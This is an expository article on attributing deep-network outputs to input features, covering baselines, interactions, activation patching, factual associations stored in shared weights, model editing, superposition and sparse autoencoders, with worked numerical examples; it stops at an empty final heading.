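# Attributing a deep network's outputs to input features when its representations are distributed

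## What it means to attribute an output to an input

Feature attribution is the task of dividing the credit for one output of a trained model among the parts of the input that led to it. For example, if an image classifier labels a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball as "pomeranian", the task is to identify which pixels led to that label. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across such a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at every position. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if the ball was still visible, the top label became "tennis ball". At most other positions, the label did not change.

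The dog's face mattered to the output, but it is harder to settle how much it mattered, compared with what, and whether the left eye should get separate credit. In a hand-written program, someone could look up the rule that produced the output, but a deep network has no list of rules. Zeiler and Fergus's classifier takes in 150,528 numbers (224 by 224 pixels, three colours each) and passes them through eight layers of arithmetic, whose constants were set by training on 1.3 million images. Whatever it learned about dogs is spread across those constants.

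A *unit*, or neuron, is one number that a network computes on the way from input to output. Typically the network multiplies each incoming number by a *weight*, a constant fixed during training, then adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. Units are arranged in *layers*, and the network computes each layer from the values in the layers before it. An *activation* is the value of a unit on a particular input, or the whole list of values in a layer. Finally, the network computes a raw score, or *logit*, for each possible output and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

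Language models first split text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The splits can look arbitrary. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool for looking inside language models, reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum". Most language models are transformers, which keep a vector called the *residual stream* at every token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's starting vector and everything earlier layers have added. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back, and the stream itself does no processing. In a large model, the vector can be tens of thousands of numbers long.

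### The easy case: a linear model

Rousseeuw (2024), in *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot*, gives this formula for predicting a car's horsepower:

$$\widehat{hp} = 2.466 \times \text{top speed} - 13.13 \times \text{length} + 0.063 \times \text{displacement} - 206.9$$

A hypothetical car has a top speed of 130 miles per hour, a length of 4.5 metres and an engine displacement of 2,000 cubic centimetres. Its top speed contributes 2.466 × 130 = 320.6 to the predicted horsepower, its length −13.13 × 4.5 = −59.1, and its engine displacement 0.063 × 2,000 = 126.0. Adding these to the constant of −206.9 gives a prediction of 180.6 horsepower.

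Each input's credit is its weight times its value. This is hard to dispute, because one more mile per hour adds 2.466 horsepower whatever the length and engine. The weights alone would be misleading because they depend on the units. Length has by far the largest weight but contributes the least, and measuring it in centimetres instead of metres would make its weight a hundred times smaller without changing its contribution.

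There is an oddity in this calculation. Weight times value implicitly compares the car with one that has no speed, no length and no engine, for which the formula predicts −206.9 horsepower. The reference input in such a comparison is the *baseline*, and a real car makes a better one. Suppose the baseline car reaches 110 mph, is 4.2 metres long and has a 1,400 cc engine, so that the formula gives it 97.4 horsepower. The first car beats it by 83.2. Top speed now gets 2.466 × 20 = 49.3 of that difference, length −3.9 and the engine 37.8, which add up to 83.2 as they should. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, write the general rule, with $\beta_i$ for the weight, $x_i$ for the value and $\tilde{x}_i$ for the baseline value, as

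$$a_i = \beta_i (x_i - \tilde{x}_i), \qquad \sum_i a_i = f(x) - f(\tilde{x}).$$

The second equation is *completeness*, which means that the credits add up to the output minus the baseline output. Even here, the credits depend heavily on the baseline. If the baseline car also reached 130 mph, top speed would get no credit.

The choice of baseline is less obvious for a photograph than for a car, which can be compared with another car. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* uses a black image, on the grounds that the baseline should be neutral, with a score close to zero for the label in question. The post explains that a baseline is needed because people who blame an outcome on a cause are comparing it with what would have happened without that cause. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list other common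 choices, including the average input, a blurred copy of the image, and a set of samples from the training data.

Rousseeuw takes the average case as the baseline, which makes it easy to see how attributing one output differs from explaining a model in general. A car with an average top speed gets zero credit for top speed, even if top speed separates the cars in the dataset better than anything else. Rousseeuw also fits a model to 1,000 German loan applications, where the purpose of the loan has the largest effect overall. The first applicant is a woman in her sixties who wants a small, short loan to buy a television. Her predicted chance of success is over 90%, and every term in her prediction is above average except the one for her high interest rate. That breakdown is hers alone, and another applicant would get a different one. (The terms in this model add up to a logit, which the model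 then converts into a probability. Credits that add up on one scale do not in general add up on the other.)

Sarpong and Commey use *attribution* only for splitting a single prediction into contributions. They use *interpretability* for a property of the whole model, which is how well a person can predict, audit or modify its behaviour from its structure.

### What a hidden layer changes

Inspection works for the car formula but fails for a deep network. The Inception image classifier has 22 layers, according to Unofficial Google Data Science. The weights on the pixels leave out most of the computation, and the weights in later layers apply to quantities with no obvious meaning.

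Depth alone would be harmless. A stack of layers that only multiply and add collapses into one linear formula, and the old answer still holds. The trouble comes from the simple function at the end of each unit. A common choice, the rectifier or ReLU, replaces any negative sum with zero. Consider a single such unit with two inputs, each either 0 or 1:

$$h = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

This unit's value is 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. Turning on $x_1$ raises the output from 0 to 1 if $x_2$ is on but changes nothing if $x_2$ is off, so the effect of $x_1$ has no fixed size. Butler and colleagues make the same point with the function $3x_1x_2$, where we can state the influence of $x_1$ only by fixing $x_2$ or averaging over it. An *interaction* is the part of an output that depends on features jointly in this way.

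Removing one input at a time does not solve the problem. Suppose both inputs are on. If the unit is on only when both inputs are on, removing either one reduces its output from 1 to 0, so each input seems to account for the full output, and the credits add up to 2. If the unit is on when *either* input is on, removing one changes nothing, so both inputs get zero credit even though the output is 1.

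Some methods split the credit for the first unit equally between its inputs, which looks fair, but a different baseline can change that split too. When its inputs are 0 or 1, the unit behaves like the product $x_1x_2$. Sarpong and Commey analyze this product at the input (1, 1) using Integrated Gradients, which averages the output's rate of change along a straight line from the baseline to the input. With a baseline of (0, 0), the method gives each input half the credit. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives all the credit to $x_2$, because only $x_2$ has changed. Neither attribution is wrong, even though the model and the prediction are the same in both cases.

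*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) separates two effects that a single score combines. The standalone effect is the change in output from adding one feature of the input to a background example. The in-context effect is the change from removing that feature from the full input. The difference between them is the interaction. With a background of zeros, each input to the unit that requires both has a standalone effect of 0 and an in-context effect of 1. For the either-or unit, these values are reversed.

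Across eight real datasets, Oh examined pairs of features with nearly identical scores from SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values (a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff). Between 45% and 57% of these pairs acted in different ways. For example, the other features might amplify one feature in a pair and make the other redundant. These results suggest that the problem is common in ordinary models, but the percentages do not carry over to image networks because Oh's data were tables, with columns such as smoking status and body-mass index.

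It is possible to say how far the linear answer survives. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider every method that meets three common requirements: completeness, zero credit for a feature that never affects the output, and credits for a sum of models that equal the sum of the credits. For a smooth model, they prove, any such method must return the gradient (the output's rate of change with each input) times the input minus the baseline, plus a remainder. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and small changes to the model change the credits only a little, the remainder is no larger than

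$$\tfrac{1}{2} L\, d\, M,$$

where $d$ is the number of input features, $M$ measures how sharply the model curves at its worst, and $L$ measures how strongly the method's credits respond to changes in the model. A linear model has $M = 0$, the remainder vanishes, and all these methods agree with the car calculation. With 150,528 inputs and a function full of bends, the bound leaves a great deal of room for disagreement.

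### Ablation and activation patching

*Ablation* means removing or overwriting something and observing how the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus's grey square ablates a region of the input, but units inside the network can be ablated too. Suppose a unit has an activation of 3 and feeds only the "dog" logit, through a weight of 2. Overwriting the activation with zero lowers the logit by 6. If the unit's average over a dataset is 2.5, overwriting it with that average lowers the logit by only 1. The replacement value is a baseline in both cases. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the average as slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for an activation.

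*Activation patching* overwrites an activation with its value from a different run. The experimenter runs a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with one saved activation copied in. If the model now completes the sentence with "Paris" instead of "Rome", that activation was enough to change the answer. Lincroft and colleagues show an example in which the copied activation came from the word "Tower" at layer 20. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) measures the effect by comparing the probability of "Paris" with and without the patch.

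Patching is more precise than plain ablation. An activation in the Colosseum run may carry several facts, such as the sentence being in English and the landmark being the Colosseum. Zeroing the activation removes all of them. Replacing it with the activation from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain, while using an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence changes only the language. However, a patching result holds only for the difference between the two prompts.

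Here too, components can interact, so an experimenter who copies them in only one direction between runs can miss some that matter. If a later component needs both A and B, copying just one of them from the run with the right answer into the run with the wrong answer doesn't restore the right answer. Copying either one in the opposite direction breaks the right answer, which shows that both matter. If the later component needs only one of the two, copying either into the wrong run restores the right answer, but copying either into the right run changes nothing.

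### What each kind of method takes in and gives out

So far, "feature" has mostly meant an *input feature*, such as a pixel, an image region, a token, or a column in a table. Researchers also use the word for *internal features*, which are properties that a network represents in its activations, such as the presence of a dog's face. Internal features often don't correspond to single units, because networks store many properties in overlapping patterns. In that case, an internal feature is a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a particular weighted combination of units.

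The strongest feature inside a network does not necessarily have the most influence on its output. When Zeiler and Fergus tested a photograph of a car, the strongest group of units in the fifth layer responded to text on the bodywork, but covering the wheel lowered the probability of the correct label the most. In another photograph, the strongest group responded to faces, while the label depended on a dog.

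An attribution method takes a model, one input, a chosen output and usually a baseline. It returns one signed number for each input feature. For an image, these numbers form a heatmap, which does not show the model's intermediate steps between the pixels and the label.

A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. Training one requires a layer's activations on many inputs, along with the correct value of the property for each. Researchers can then check how accurate its predictions are. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this kind of work flourished between 2016 and 2019, with probes for sentence length and syntactic categories, among others. Researchers have to choose the property beforehand, which *Probing Classifiers* (2021) treats as an inherent limit of the approach.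 An accurate probe shows only that the activations contain information about the property, and the network may not use that information.

Tracing through internal features requires one prompt, one output token and a second model trained to re-express the network's computation in terms of internal features. The result is an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how tokens and internal features contribute to one another and to the output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". In their graph, paths run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through internal features that promote each word's first letter. The strength of each link is the activation of the source times a weight, as in the car formula. The formula applies because the method holds several of the network's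 nonlinear parts fixed at their values on that prompt.

An output can also be attributed to things other than the input. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes feature attribution, which scores parts of the input, from component attribution, which scores parts of the network such as units or layers, and data attribution, which scores training examples. For the Pomeranian, these methods could score the pixels of its face, a group of units in the fifth layer, or the dog photographs in the training set, respectively.

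## How networks store associations in shared weights

When a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", the link between the tower and the city must come from its weights, because the prompt doesn't contain it. Unlike a database, a network doesn't keep each link in a separate entry that someone could find, correct or delete without touching any other. The standard explanation of how networks store these links dates from 1986, and a matrix with eight weights is enough to illustrate it.

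### Connection strengths instead of copies

*The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, by McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton, describes networks that store only the strengths of the connections between their units, now called weights. These weights re-create a pattern of activations when the right input comes in. Most models of memory at the time instead stored a copy of each pattern, and remembering meant finding the copy.

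*Distributed Representations*, a companion chapter by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, describes codes in which each item is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many items. Each connection then helps to store many patterns, so no pattern has its own separate location. Training adds an item without erasing the old ones by changing a very large number of weights very slightly. These small changes add up for the new pattern because they all push in the same direction, but they mostly cancel for an unrelated pattern because some help and some hinder.

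Shared weights can also produce rule-like behaviour. McClelland and colleagues describe a network that learned to turn English verbs into their past tenses from examples alone. It began to add "-ed" to verbs it had not been trained on, and it also made childlike errors such as "camed". This behaviour came from connection strengths built up over many examples, and no part of the network contained the rule itself.

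### An associator with eight weights

McClelland and colleagues' simplest example is a *pattern associator*, with four units for the sight of an object and four for its smell. The network should produce the right smell when given the sight of a rose or a steak. The learning rule, a version of one proposed by the psychologist Donald Hebb in 1949, changes each connection's weight in proportion to the product of the activations at its two ends. They worked out one set of weights for the rose and another for the steak, then added the two sets together. The combined weights produced the right smell for both.

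A smaller version has four input units and two output units. Call the input pattern a *key*, $k$, and the pattern it should produce a *value*, $v$. The two pairs to store are

$$k_1 = \tfrac12(1,1,1,1),\; v_1 = (1,1) \qquad\text{and}\qquad k_2 = \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1),\; v_2 = (1,-1).$$

Hebb's rule multiplies every number in the value by every number in the key. The resulting table of products is the *outer product*, $vk^\top$. (Outer products also appear in tensor-product codes, which use them to tie a role to whatever fills it.) Adding the two outer products gives the weights:

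$$W = \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\end{pmatrix} + \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&1&-1\\-1&1&-1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&1&0\\0&1&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Recall takes one matrix multiplication. For $k_1$, the first output unit receives 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ + 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = 1, and the second also receives 1, so the output is (1, 1). For $k_2$, the output is (1, −1), and both outputs are correct.

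Both pairs contribute to each of the eight weights. The first pair adds ½ to every weight and the second adds either ½ or −½, so a weight is 1 where the contributions agree and 0 where they cancel. The zeros are also part of the memory, since removing the first pair would lower every weight by ½ and turn each 0 into −½.

The weights don't determine which key-value pairs were stored. Storing the value $(\sqrt2, 0)$ under the key $(1,0,1,0)/\sqrt2$ and the value $(0,\sqrt2)$ under the key $(0,1,0,1)/\sqrt2$ gives exactly the same matrix. There are infinitely many such decompositions, because any two perpendicular unit vectors in the same plane as $k_1$ and $k_2$ can serve as the keys. Someone who found $W$ inside a trained network could compute its output for any input without being able to tell which pairs its designer had meant to store.

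The exception is when each key turns on a single, different input unit, as in (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). Each value then fills its own column of the weight matrix and can be read directly from it. Whether an association has a specific location in the weights therefore depends on how the network codes its inputs.

### Interference

The two keys above are perpendicular, meaning that their dot product (multiply matching entries, then add) is zero. In general, presenting a key $k_i$ of length one to a sum of outer products returns

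$$Wk_i = v_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (k_j \cdot k_i)\, v_j,$$

which is the right value plus a share of every other value whose key overlaps with $k_i$.

A third key, $k_3 = \tfrac12(1,1,1,-1)$, has a dot product of ½ with each of the first two. Even with nothing stored under this key, the matrix returns (1, 0) for it, which is half of $v_1$ plus half of $v_2$. Hinton and colleagues regard this effect as one of the most useful properties of distributed codes. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, and its pattern for gorillas resembles its pattern for chimpanzees, its predictions about gorillas change too. When the items are unrelated, they call the effect *interference*, although the arithmetic is the same.

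Storing the value $v_3 = (-1, 1)$ under $k_3$ by adding their outer product changes the outputs for the three keys to (0.5, 1.5), (0.5, −0.5) and (0, 1), none of which is exactly right. However, a language model only needs the right answer to score higher than the others, where an answer's score is the dot product of its vector with the output. The right answer still scores highest for the first two keys. For $k_3$, the scores of $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ are 1, −1 and 1, so the right answer ties with a wrong one.

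Adding outer products does not make the best use of the eight weights. The matrix with rows (1, −2, 1, 2) and (0, 2, 0, 0) returns all three values exactly. We can find it by starting from $W$ and adding a correction only along (0, ½, 0, −½), the part of $k_3$ that overlaps with neither earlier key. McClelland and colleagues noted that the simple Hebb rule works only for uncorrelated patterns, and that more sophisticated learning rules avoid this limit.

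### How many pairs a matrix can hold

A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular keys, so a square matrix with a million weights could store only 1,000 associations if its keys had to be perpendicular. Random keys in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, however, and a matrix can store far more associations if a little interference is acceptable. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that a sum of outer products can give the right answer the top score for about $d^2$ pairs, up to logarithmic factors, so storage grows roughly with the number of weights. They call this overlap of outer products a superposition, a word that researchers also use for overlapping properties in a layer's activations.

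Each layer of a transformer has two parts. *Attention* copies information between token positions, and a *multilayer perceptron*, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately, using two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. Nichani and colleagues trained small transformers on made-up facts, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an answer, with the subject and relation hidden among irrelevant tokens. The number of facts a model could learn grew in proportion to its number of weights. Either part of the layer could store the facts, so a model with too few MLP weights could use attention weights instead, as long as it had enough attention to pick out the relevant tokens.

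In the analysis of training, a simplified model also went through a stage where it used only the relation. When asked for the capital of France, it would name the capital of a random country.

In 2026, Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, proved exactly where the limit lies for random keys and values. As the dimension grows, a $d \times d$ matrix can give the right answer the top score for all $n$ pairs if $d^2$ is above

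$$2\,n \ln n,$$

and below that no matrix can, however cleverly someone chooses its weights. Their rough argument for the formula is short. Scale the vectors so that the right answer scores about 1. Interference gives each wrong answer a random score with a typical size of $\sqrt{n}/d$. The largest of $n$ such scores is about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ times the typical size, and it reaches 1 when $d^2 = 2n\ln n$. The logarithm is the cost of having to beat the luckiest wrong answer, which gets luckier as the list of candidates grows.

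The plain sum of outer products needs four times as many weights, $8\,n\ln n$. With only $2\,n\ln n$ weights, it handles most pairs well but fails on a few, so Barnfield and colleagues set aside a small block of dimensions to repair those. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, reached the same threshold through a simplified problem in which every key has its own list of wrong answers. They also found that the best matrix beats the plain sum by raising each correct score just above the highest wrong score, whereas the plain sum's correct scores vary widely.

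These formulas give the following capacities:

| Dimension $d$ | Weights | Perpendicular keys | Sum of outer products | Best possible matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 230 | 755 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 1,000 | 13,200 | 46,500 |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 10,000 | 911,000 | 3.3 million |

The last two columns are approximate because the thresholds are exact only in the limit of large $d$, and Giorlandino and colleagues found that trained matrices of ordinary size store somewhat more. Capacity also depends on the task. A Hopfield network, a classic model that has to reproduce whole patterns instead of picking from a list, stores only about $0.14d$ patterns, or 140 at a dimension of 1,000.

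At that dimension the best matrix has an average of about 21 weights per pair, though the weights aren't divided among the pairs. Choosing one answer out of $n$ takes $\log_2 n$ bits, so the threshold is 0.72 bits per weight. Trained transformers appear to store more per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites two earlier estimates, of about 2 and 3.6 bits. The comparison is loose because a transformer also learns its keys and has nonlinear layers. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights would hold about two gigabytes of knowledge.

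### Tracing facts to layers

Even if no single weight holds a fact, the fact could depend on one small region of a model, such as a particular layer. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for such regions with *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching in which both runs use the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the second run, they added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually makes the model get the answer wrong. They then restored one activation from the clean run, at one token and one layer, and measured how much this alone brought back the probability of "Seattle".

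Meng and colleagues averaged this recovery over 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, on the last token of the subject, raised it by 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs raised it by up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name.

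They tested this by rewriting facts. Their method, ROME, treats one matrix in a middle-layer MLP as an associative memory like $W$. The key $k_*$ is the activation that the subject's name produces, and the value $v_*$ is a vector that makes the model give the new answer, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle. The edit is

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*},$$

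where $C$ records which directions other keys tend to use, as estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ steers the change away from those directions, much as the correction for $k_3$ avoided $k_1$ and $k_2$. On a standard set of 10,000 edits, the model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, how well an edit worked had little to do with where tracing located the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared the two for 652 facts that the model could reproduce. If the edits worked because tracing had found where the facts were, editing a layer should have worked best for the facts that tracing located there. At layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone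 explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so this result left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these tests, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving much of it unexplained, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

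The likely reason is that layers add their results to a shared residual stream. If layer 15 adds the vector for "Seattle", an edit at layer 6 can add something that outweighs it. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could hold any fact. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can change the answer, but not that the original answer came from there. Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with revealing the role of the subject's last token. In their view, it addresses a different question, about which activations carry the information during a run.

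### Several routes to one fact, and single units for one person

Later experiments indicate that factual retrieval is more distributed than earlier work suggested in some respects and less in others. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested which layers must process the name "Angela Merkel" before a model can give her mother tongue. They fed the other layers activations from a prompt about Bill Gates, and skipped as many layers as they could while the answer remained "German". Across 2,000 facts in Llama 3.1 8B, the necessary route averaged 5.9 steps, counting the initial token vectors as one. A third of the routes skipped at least one layer, compared with 79% in Qwen3 8B.

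For about 80% of facts in both models, Hochman and colleagues also found a second route, usually longer and through later layers. This second route could help explain why editing and tracing disagree, since an edit may succeed at any step the computation passes through. It remains unclear whether the models use the second routes normally or only when an experimenter blocks the first.

Whether a model can recall a fact also depends on how the question is worded. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, followed a 7-billion-weight model, OLMo-3, through 105 stages of training. If all question formats drew on one store, a model that could give a country's capital in one format should be able to give it in any other format it had mastered. In 47.9% of the cases they could test, it could not. They then searched four other finished models for small sets of units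 and attention components that mattered for one fact in one format. For the official languages of countries in OLMo-2-7B, removing such a set cut accuracy on its target by 29% to 89%, while accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts, fell by at most 8%. Their search was constrained to keep the sets for different formats apart, but sets found without that constraint hardly overlapped either. So facts do not seem to be spread evenly over the whole model, but deleting or correcting a fact in one format may leave it intact in others.

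In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) present the best evidence for something like an address. They looked for single MLP units that respond strongly to one person or place, whatever the prompt asks about it. In Qwen2.5-7B, they found a candidate for each of 200 popular entities, nearly all in the first six layers. Multiplying the activation of the Barack Obama unit by −3 cut the model's recall of facts about him to 12% of its normal level but barely changed its recall of facts about Donald Trump. The same unit responded to most misspellings of Obama's name. Of the 200 candidates, 131 passed this kind of test.

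Yona and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They replaced the name in a question with "X", gave the model an average entity's activation at that position, and switched on the unit for the missing name. On questions the model could answer when the name was included, the right answer was among its top five predictions 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they switched on another entity's unit.

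These units come close to the exceptional case in which each key has only one active input unit, but they look more like keys than records. The Obama unit affects many facts about Obama, and later layers still have to turn its output into a birthplace or a spouse. The effects were weaker in the other six models, and 69 of the 200 candidates failed even in the best model.

No one can explain an answer in any of these cases by finding the entry it came from. For example, the eight-weight matrix returned (1, 0) for $k_3$ before anyone had stored a value for that key, so no list of stored pairs would contain that answer. The calculation does explain it. The first output is 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ + 1 × ½ + 0 × (−½), so the first and third inputs contribute half each. The same weights give a different breakdown of the second output when the input is $k_2$. Any explanation of a network's answer must likewise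 start from the activations that a particular input produced and how the weights transformed them.

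## How many features share the same units, and how they are separated

Activations would be easy to interpret if each unit represented one thing, an arrangement called a *local code*. If a unit's value measured how clearly a photograph showed a car, any credit assigned to the unit would belong to the car. But with a local code, a layer of 1,000 units could represent only 1,000 things.

Distributed codes avoid that limit, and a note from Anthropic distinguishes two ways to do this, composition and superposition. In composition, a red circle activates one unit for "red" and another for "circle". Many units are active at once, but each has a single meaning. In superposition, an internal feature is a direction across many units, and each unit takes part in several unrelated features. A network can use both, but they trade off against each other.

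A unit that responds to several unrelated things is *polysemantic*. The best-known example, in an image model, responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Suppose its value is 3 for a photograph of a cat sitting on a car, and it feeds the "car" logit through a weight of 2, so ablating it lowers the logit by 6. Someone who labelled the unit "car front" would give all 6 to the car. But if the cat's face supplied 2 of the 3, the car supplied only 1 and should get only 2 of the 6. The score of 6 is correct for the unit, but it doesn't divide the credit between the cat and the car.

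### A toy model of superposition

According to the superposition hypothesis, we should expect polysemantic units when a layer represents more features than it has units. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) states the hypothesis as a chain of inequalities, with far fewer active features than units, far fewer units than features, and far fewer features than possible combinations of features.

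A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions for two reasons. First, the features' directions only have to be *nearly* perpendicular, like the keys of an associative memory, and the number of such directions that can fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Second, most features are absent most of the time (few tokens refer to Martin Luther King), so two features with overlapping directions rarely interfere with each other.

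Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks do learn such codes. They made up $n$ features, each of which was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. A network had to squeeze the list of features $x$ through a smaller number of hidden units $h$ and then recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

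Column $i$ of $W$, written $W_i$, is the direction that represents feature $i$. Training minimized the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$, with more weight on features that Elhage and colleagues designated as important.

A network with two hidden units and five input features stored more of the features when each appeared less often. When all five were always present, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs, with the members of a pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had hidden units.

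Three features in two dimensions are enough to show why. If the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle:

$$W_1 = (1, 0), \quad W_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad W_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The dot product of any two of these directions is −½, so a feature with the value 1 changes the reading for each of the others by −½. That is the interference. With $b$ set to zero, the network gives these outputs:

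| Features present | Hidden units | Readings before the ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (½, 0.87) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When a feature appears alone, all the interference it causes is negative, so the ReLU removes it. When two appear together, each comes out at half its value, and when all three appear, they cancel out.

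Whether the triangle is a good arrangement depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is present with probability $p$, independently of the others, and has the value 1 when present. The triangle makes a squared error of ½ when two features are present and 3 when all three are, which averages to $\tfrac32 p^2(1+p)$. Giving two features a hidden unit each and always guessing $p$ for the third has an average error of $p(1-p)$. The triangle has the smaller error when $p$ is below $\tfrac13$, and the alternative does when $p$ is above it. For features that appear 5% of the time, the triangle's error is about 0.004 and the alternative's is 0.048. Elhage and colleagues found similarly abrupt switches in their trained networks, which they compare to phase changes in physics.

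To calculate how much of a dimension each feature gets, they also rescale the feature's direction to length one, take its dot product with every feature's original direction (including its own), and add up the squares. The feature's share is the squared length of its original direction divided by that sum. In the triangle, each share is 1 / (1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔, so the three shares add up to 2, the number of dimensions available.

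Neither hidden unit in the triangle stands for a feature, and scores for the units can mislead badly. If only feature 2 is present, ablating the second unit lowers the output for feature 2 from 1 to ¼ and makes feature 3, which is absent, appear at ¼. If features 2 and 3 are both present, the second unit's value is zero, so ablating it changes nothing, even though it is the only unit whose value differs between the two features.

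The triangle's hidden units also have no special status, because rotating $h$ by any angle and rotating the next weights to match would leave the output unchanged. The same is true of a transformer's residual stream. Inside an MLP, each unit passes through the nonlinear function separately, which encourages features to line up with units during training. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a *privileged basis*. They also warn that it is very unclear how far their results carry over to real networks, and that the neat geometry may partly be a quirk of the toy model.

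### Separating the features with a sparse autoencoder

In the toy model, the experimenters know the features because they defined them. In a real network, they have to find the feature directions from the activations alone, usually with a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a second model trained to reconstruct a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary. The dictionary contains more directions than the layer has units, often many times more.

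The autoencoder takes in an activation vector $h$. Its first half, the encoder, computes a value for every dictionary entry:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big).$$

The ReLU sets most of these values to zero. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each remaining value by its entry's direction and adds up the results:

$$\hat h = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

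Training adjusts both halves on a large number of activations to make

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

as small as possible. The first term is the *reconstruction error*. The second is a *sparsity penalty*, which charges for every entry in use, at a rate $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. Researchers then label each entry by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

In the triangle, when features 1 and 2 are both present, the hidden units hold (½, 0.87), which equals $W_1 + W_2$. Because the three directions add up to zero, it also equals $2W_1 + 2W_2 + W_3$ and infinitely many other combinations. The penalty favours the right combination, $W_1 + W_2$, because its coefficients add up to 2, while those of the second add up to 5.

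But the penalty also lowers the autoencoder's estimates of feature values. For a single feature with the value 1, the loss is $(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = 1 - \lambda/2$. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the estimate is 0.9.

A more basic limit is that the encoder can measure feature 1 correctly, whether or not features 2 and 3 are present, only if its weights for feature 1 are perpendicular to both $W_2$ and $W_3$. In two dimensions, only zero weights meet that condition, and they would not respond to feature 1 either. If the encoder uses the triangle's own directions as weights, it outputs ½ for each of two features present together, and the decoder rebuilds a vector half as long as the original.

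### What the learned features miss

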